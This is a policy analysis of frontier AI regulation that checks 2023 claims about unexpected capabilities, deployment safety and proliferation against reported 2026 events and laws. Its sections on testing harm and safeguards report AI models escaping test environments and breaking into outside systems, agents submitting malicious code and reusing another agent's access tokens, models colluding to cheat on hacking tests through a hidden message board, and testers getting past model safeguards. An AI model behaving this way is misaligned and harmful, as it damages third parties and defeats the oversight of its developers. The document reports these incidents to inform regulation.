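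Carpenter and Ezell suggested that pre-market approval may work partly because an industry has few enough companies for a regulator to watch. If so, subsidies that brought in many new developers would help competition but make the regulator's job harder.

Antitrust law also would not fully resolve Howard's objection, because even several competing companies would have much more power over their models than the public would. He proposed making powerful models open so that experts everywhere could study them and defend against misuse. That would reduce the companies' advantage but give attackers the same models. Howard was confident that the many people who wanted to protect others would outmatch the attackers. Seger and colleagues were much less confident, because flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software.

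### Approving a product when tests may miss the danger

The calls for an "FDA for AI" rest on the assumption that testing can show whether a product is safe enough to sell. This is doubtful because the unexpected capabilities problem includes dangers that tests do not reveal.

Carpenter and Ezell studied what makes approval regulation work. They defined it as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the regulator can refuse, the company has a reason to test more thoroughly than it otherwise would. A company that expects to apply again also has a reason to be honest, because its future profits depend on the regulator's trust.

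Drugs suit this system well. The regulator can identify the molecule and the company, and can see that trials are taking place. It also usually knows where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to detect liver damage and estimate how likely it is. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular kind of damage, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 would. This holds only if the patients in the trial are similar to those who will take the drug later.

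The same calculation is much less useful for a language model. If 3,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answers, the result applies to prompts of the kind the testers chose, and an attacker can look for a different kind. The testers may also have checked for help with weapons when the real danger was something they had not imagined, in which case no number of prompts would reveal it. Carpenter and Ezell compared this to the tests financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

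A regulator would have to decide without complete information in several situations, and the power to approve or refuse a model helps much more in some of them than in others.

| What the regulator does not know | What approval power adds |
|---|---|
| The results of some of the developer's tests | The regulator can refuse to decide until it has them |
| How people have modified a model since its approval | Little, unless the approval has conditions and the developer still controls the weights |
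| That a developer exists | Nothing, until the regulator finds the developer some other way |
| That a model has a danger the tests did not reveal | Nothing directly, although the regulator can demand stronger evidence of safety |

A medicine can cause a disaster because nobody ran an available test or because nobody knew about the danger. *Certified Safe* describes a case of the first kind, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company put on sale in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The first laboratory to test the medicine for toxicity found the poison. The following year, Congress passed a law that required evidence of safety. Such a law could have prevented the disaster by making the company run a test that already existed.

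The thalidomide case is closer to the problem of unexpected AI capabilities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug in the early 1960s, before researchers found that it caused birth defects. No test had revealed the harm, but the company had to prove that the drug was safe, and Kelsey was not satisfied with its evidence. The power to refuse approval can therefore protect the public from an unknown danger. But a regulator that refuses whenever it has doubts will also keep useful products off the market, and one success does not show that regulators can usually tell dangerous products from safe ones.

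*Certified Safe* proposes a way to apply this approach to AI, based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft. A company would need permission for any training run above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing the model, and the company would plan an experiment to check each one. The company would run the experiments once the model was finished, and a model that passed would receive a document stating how the company could deploy it and what monitoring it needed.

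The regulator would write the list during training, so it could add requirements if the model developed faster than expected or showed an unforeseen ability. But the list would still have to be specific enough to test and complete enough to show that the model was ready for release. *Certified Safe* names this as one of the main challenges, along with designing reliable experiments. The comparison with aircraft does little to solve it, because an aircraft has a known purpose. Guha and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows all the uses of a foundation model when it is created, and contrasted this with crash tests for cars, which imitate common real-world accidents.

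Tests after release could catch some of what earlier tests miss, but companies often neglect required tests once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cited a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator would need the power to suspend a model if its developer did not keep testing it, and suspension would work only while the developer controlled the weights.

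A regulator can reasonably approve a model even though tests may have missed a danger, as long as approval means only that the model passed the known tests and that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, given how many people would have access and how easily the company could withdraw it. A licence with conditions, such as a gradual release or a ban on publishing the weights, suits this decision better than a simple yes or no. Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet, but could develop as testing improved.

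### Learning from incidents and lighter rules

Guha and colleagues wanted governments to start by learning more. Their main recommendation was adverse-event reporting, in which developers and others tell the government when an AI system causes harm or a dangerous incident occurs. The FDA collects such reports about drugs and medical devices, and other US agencies do so for aviation accidents and consumer products. Officials could look for patterns in the reports and then write rules for problems that had appeared. A reporting system would need much less expertise than a licensing agency and could record dangers that nobody had predicted. A registry would help officials tell which reports concerned the same model.

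Companies can sometimes report problems before a customer is harmed. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office. Other companies might be less open, and a duty to report does little if nobody enforces it. Guha and colleagues cited a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent had broken US rules on reporting results, while officials avoided imposing penalties.

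Their other recommendations included independent audits, overseen by a body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They opposed a new agency for all of AI because at least eight agencies already had relevant powers and the government was short of technical experts. Wheeler disagreed, and wanted to keep the new agency and the safety standards from Altman's proposal but drop the licence. He also wanted standards to apply to all developers, not only the largest.

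Wheeler's model was the FCC's rules for electronic devices, which limit radio interference without telling manufacturers how to design their products. This approach avoids giving special rights to a few companies, but somebody has to decide which effects to limit. A regulator can set a limit on radio interference because engineers know how to measure it, but cannot set one for a capability that nobody has discovered.

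The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommended could help, because a duty to make systems safe could apply to a danger that no rule mentions. But their approach relied on close supervision, which would be difficult because, as they acknowledged, regulators had limited expertise and access to information. They called for governments to build up that expertise urgently. They also assumed that developers could cope with uncertainty about what the law required, which is more plausible for a large company with many lawyers than for a small one. Guha and colleagues worried that if Congress set general principles without deciding between conflicting goals, such as openness and security, companies and officials would make those choices.

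Carpenter and Ezell saw lighter rules as a possible route to approval regulation. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block most of them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as researchers developed better trials and public crises created pressure for reform. The same gradual approach would give an AI regulator time to find out which tests predict real harm. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged its main weakness, that society might not easily recover from the most severe AI risks, and said these might justify stricter regulation from the start.

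## How the three claims have held up since 2023

The claims of July 2023 can now be checked against three years of later evidence. Anderljung and colleagues had to rely mainly on test scores and anecdotes about models that were not dangerous. By late 2026, government testers were measuring whether models could break into computer networks, and hacking was one of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities. Most of the new evidence concerns hacking, partly because testers can build a network and see whether a model gets in. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons or disinformation.

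### A steady trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length, measured by the time people needed, at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

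*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimates of how long each task takes people as exact, although some come from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the estimates, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62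 hours.

Equal steps on the chart can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

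The trend has also become steeper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Extending the 210-day trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of seven or eight hours by November 2026, less than a third of what METR reported. This comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

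The pace may be changing again. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

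Progress is also less regular outside tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically checking its answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

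### Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much more abrupt change when it tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, which contained a weak point for models to find, Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

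| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs give 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions.

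Those conditions were easier than AISI had planned because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can get into one from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network.

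The setup error would explain the difference between the models only if Sol had started without the same access. Other explanations are possible. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. Thesis9 also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the gap could reflect a difference between product lines rather than generations.

Even so, the result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had already raised its forecasts several times that year. Both Astra models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

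### Why the average is easier to predict

METR's curve is much more gradual than the Zero Energy results. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80 percent chance on tasks that take 25 minutes. On a curve of that shape, a model's chance of success at a fixed task length would rise from 5 percent to 95 percent over about ten doublings of the time horizon, which would take about three years at METR's current rate. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from always failing, with one released in July, to always succeeding, with one that AISI tested in November.

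The two findings are compatible because METR's curve is an average over many tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each new model suddenly masters eight more of them. The average score rises by eight points each time, so a forecaster can predict it accurately without knowing which eight tasks will come next. If breaking into a well-defended network is one of the 100 tasks, the forecaster has little warning of when a model will be able to do it.

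Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so human time is only a rough guide to which ones a model will be able to do next. Success rates on long tasks can also change quickly, because every step has to go right. AISI's earlier network, "The Last Ones", has a 32-step attack route. If a model had a 90 percent chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish the attack 3 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance at each step, it would finish 72 percent of the time.

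AISI could count how many of those 32 steps a model completed, which is the kind of smoother progress measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. Zero Energy had no planned route, and so no obvious list of steps to count. Success on the most realistic hacking tests may therefore be the hardest to forecast from partial results.

### Forecasts compared with results

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August, though this was not a firm prediction. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, a shortfall of about eight months at that year's rate of progress.

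*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by about the time GPT-5 came out. A commenter on tdo's page put the best score at that point at 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario appeared. So the score had risen about half as much as projected.

Forecasts based on benchmarks can be much too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap comes from real work being messier than a benchmark, rather than from forecasting error.

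AISI's expectations for hacking, by contrast, were too low. All these forecasters were outside the companies. A developer that knows its own training plans could probably forecast more accurately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's coding scores, but a regulator would usually be an outsider too.

The claim that nobody can reliably predict when a particular dangerous ability will arrive has held up well for hacking. However, the original paper gave no dates or margins of error, so it is hard to say how much unpredictability it claimed. If the claim was that nothing useful about a future model is predictable, it was too pessimistic, because the overall trend in software tasks has been quite regular.

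The surprise in 2026 was also milder than the greatest concern in the 2023 paper. Everyone involved knew that models might become good at hacking. AISI had tested for it since 2023, and OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of ability that both Astra models then reached. The testers misjudged the timing. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence for repeating known tests often, but it is not an example of a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.

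### Harm during testing

Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before a model's release, partly because companies use their models internally and give early versions to outside testers. In 2026, testing itself caused incidents on real systems.

During AISI's hacking tests, staff found that an agent (a model acting on its own with software tools) had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122. In 10 of them, it found a total of 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test.

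AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the institute thought its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but that the models had gone further than it expected. In one of the incidents OpenAI acknowledged the same day, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens left by another agent to try to recover accounts.

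Models sometimes got internet access by accident. OpenAI said that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covers a similar failure in OpenAI's own testing, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers can also miss such behaviour for some time. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), a group of OpenAI's models colluded to cheat on tests of their hacking skills. They exchanged notes on a secret message board, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks.

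These incidents support the argument for rules that apply before release, because a law that protected only customers would not cover a test that damages somebody else's computer. They are weaker evidence for unexpected capabilities, because the testers already knew the models could hack and were trying to find out how well. The surprise was how the models behaved. Alignment evaluations are supposed to reveal such behavior, and even a perfect forecast of a model's skills could miss it.

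### Safeguards on released models

The deployment safety problem was the claim that keeping a released model from causing harm is difficult and never finished. AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fits this description closely. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that AISI developed a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

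An ordinary criminal might not achieve in six hours what the specialists did, and OpenAI's updates may have made the next attempt harder. But six hours of specialists' work still falls far below the standard Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, which would require getting around a model's safeguards to cost more than $100,000.

OpenAI has since relied more on controlling who gets access. Thesis9 reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with risky hacking and extra vetting for people who wanted more. A more permissive version is available only to approved security specialists, whose use OpenAI monitors. Vetting users partly addresses a difficulty the 2023 paper described, which is that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer can't see. An identity check provides some of those facts, but an approved user could still misuse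 the model or lose control of an account.

Companies have made less progress on safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that plans for this risk usually describe open research questions rather than specific protections.

The claim about safeguards has held up, but it was so vague that it could hardly have been wrong. A single successful attack shows that safeguards are imperfect, and nobody in 2023 expected perfect ones. A more useful claim would have said how much time or money it should take to get around them. Measurements like AISI's six-hour figure could test such a claim, provided that testers repeat them on later models.

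### How quickly open models catch up

In making the proliferation claim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay for hacking by comparing closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

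AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security training to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI found a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

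| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it had not tried hard to get the best performance from them.

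Hacking capabilities therefore spread about three times as fast as the 2023 paper estimated, even though AISI used a stricter measure. AISI counted only models that anyone could download, whereas the 2023 paper counted a result as reproduced even if the second developer kept its model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The claim that capabilities spread quickly has held up, but its estimate of the delay was too long. AISI did not test whether the same is true of other skills, such as biology, and its figures do not measure how often models are stolen.

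The gap in ability between open models and the leading models has narrowed, but by less than the gap in months, because the leading models are also improving faster. At the 2025 rate of doubling, a model 6 to 10 months behind would have a time horizon between about two-fifths and one-fifth as long as the leader's. At METR's latest rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind would have one between about a half and a quarter as long. These figures are only a rough guide, since METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work.

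Open models are also cheaper to use. A long attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, although each would be less likely to get far.

The safeguards on these models were easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. OpenAI's vetting of security specialists has no equivalent for a model that people run on their own computers.

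AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, and Anderljung had given the same reason for keeping the newest models under tighter control. If the delay of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, a model with similar hacking skills would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. That is far from certain, as AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match even the large improvements that closed models had made in April 2026.

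## Which of the proposed tools governments adopted

Between late 2023 and December 2026, the United States and the European Union tried most of the tools that Anderljung and colleagues had described, starting with duties to report, test and disclose. Congress, the American states and the EU passed no law requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model. In June 2026, however, the US government used other powers to control when two companies could offer their newest models.

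### Reporting above a compute threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first American threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the example figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the weights, and the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

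The test results addressed the unexpected capabilities problem, because officials would learn what a company had discovered about its model. The security reports addressed proliferation. But after filing its report, a company could go ahead without waiting for an answer, and Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that the government might have no power to stop it.

In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still listed compulsory federal testing as something Congress might consider.

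The EU put its threshold in a statute, which is harder to revoke than an executive order. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and change the threshold as algorithms improve. These powers partly address the objection that a fixed threshold misses small but capable models, although officials first have to notice such a model.

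Notification also obliges the developer to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules are the closest match to the supervision with penalties that Anderljung and colleagues described, and they cover all three problems identified in their paper.

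The Commission also published a code of practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, though they may choose another way. The code calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, as well as tests for known dangers. Few official texts address the unexpected-capabilities problem so directly. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments of this kind in companies' own safety frameworks.

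### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill did not create a licence, because the developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, but the state's attorney general could have sued.

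Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced most of the controls with disclosure.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect in January 2027.

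| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
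| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
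| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The fines in force are small. A company with $10 billion in revenue can be fined at most $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

The legal definitions also determine which company is covered in the earlier example, where Company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and Company B trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered neither company, because Company A stayed under the threshold and the bill counted further training only on models it already covered. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training and later changes together, so it would cover Company B, but with only light duties unless the company had more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's lower threshold would cover Company A even before it published the weights.

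SB 53 only partly addresses the problem of unexpected capabilities. It defines catastrophic risks as "foreseeable and material" and lists the kinds of events that count, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by a model acting largely on its own, and a model escaping control. The law requires developers to explain how they assess these risks, but not to look for others.

Its incident reports have a similar gap. Under the law, an event is a critical safety incident only if somebody has already been harmed, apart from certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If a company discovers that a new prompt brings out a dangerous ability, for example, or if a model's weights are stolen, that is not an incident unless it leads to death or injury. The reports will therefore be more useful for learning from disasters than for preventing them.

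SB 53 does, however, go further than many proposals on internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights. Both duties apply before release and serve some of the purposes of the 2023 paper's development licence, without requiring permission to train.

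New York's register lists developers, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted a register of models. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, which is an early form of specialised supervisor.

Illinois added the audits that California and New York left out. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

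All these state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to federal funding. Baker Botts' *March 2026* explains that the order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

### Voluntary early access

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into this category. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no period between that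 limited release and the public one.

The trusted partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In 2024, Anderljung and Korinek had wanted defenders to get a model before attackers did. Giving defenders early access is mainly a response to proliferation, because it assumes that similar abilities will soon be widely available.

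The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their hacking skills. In 2023, Altman and Microsoft both preferred a threshold based on capabilities to one based on computation. Because this threshold is based only on hacking, the framework would not cover a model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens unless it was also good at hacking. But government testers could well find hacking abilities that a company had missed.

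The Congressional Research Service noted that the framework could miss important models if developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also warned, as Anderljung and colleagues had in 2023, that federal files on the models could attract hackers. The order provided no new money for the work.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create such a requirement lawfully. The Commerce Department invoked an existing statute ten days after the order.

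### How the government took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because the company could not check users' nationality that quickly, it switched off both models for everyone.

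The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence of anything worse.

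This was a failure of safeguards, so it belongs to the deployment safety problem. Anthropic knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, which is why it had made two versions. It had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. They had found no general way to bypass them, and Anthropic had warned that narrower ways probably existed. A licensing agency with the same test results might have approved the model and then faced the same decision three days later.

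In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, which is the trade-off Anderljung and colleagues had described. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

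The withdrawal took effect within hours because Anthropic had not published the weights, and the models ran on servers that it and its cloud partners controlled.

### A doubtful legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce often uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and describes the breadth of the order to Anthropic as unprecedented.

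Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal difficulty. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

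The government's best reply is that access to Fable 5's answers might let some of the technology proliferate, because foreign companies can train their own models on those answers. Gudibande and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method can copy a narrow skill. The Harvard essay replies that the rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the finished version, yet giving a foreigner the finished version does not count as this kind of export.

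The letter was also broader than one of the rules it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence users from a set of countries including Russia and China, while the letter applied to foreigners from any country.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued. Such challenges are difficult because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the main federal law on judicial review of agencies.

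### GPT-5.6 and the comparison with a licence

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to release the model broadly.

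Several writers concluded that the United States was now licensing AI models in practice. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, argued that the delay to GPT-5.6 showed the government had a policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic (Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes a similar view of the June order. Adam Conner makes the fullest argument, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in an October Lawfare article (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). He argues that OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

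That is plausible, but nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. The cases also differ legally, since Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request. In both, though, the government decided when the public could use a model, which is the central feature of a deployment licence, even if most of the other features are missing.

| Feature | Deployment licence proposed in 2023 | US practice in 2026 |
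|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law that requires permission before wide release | Export controls for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, after an order that disclaimed licensing |
| Models covered | Foundation models that could pose severe risks of any kind | Models that the NSA's director designates for their hacking skills, though the action against Anthropic came before the framework existed |
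| Criteria | Safety standards written with companies, experts and the public | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Who decides | A regulator with technical expertise, advised by outside experts | Officials in several agencies and the White House |
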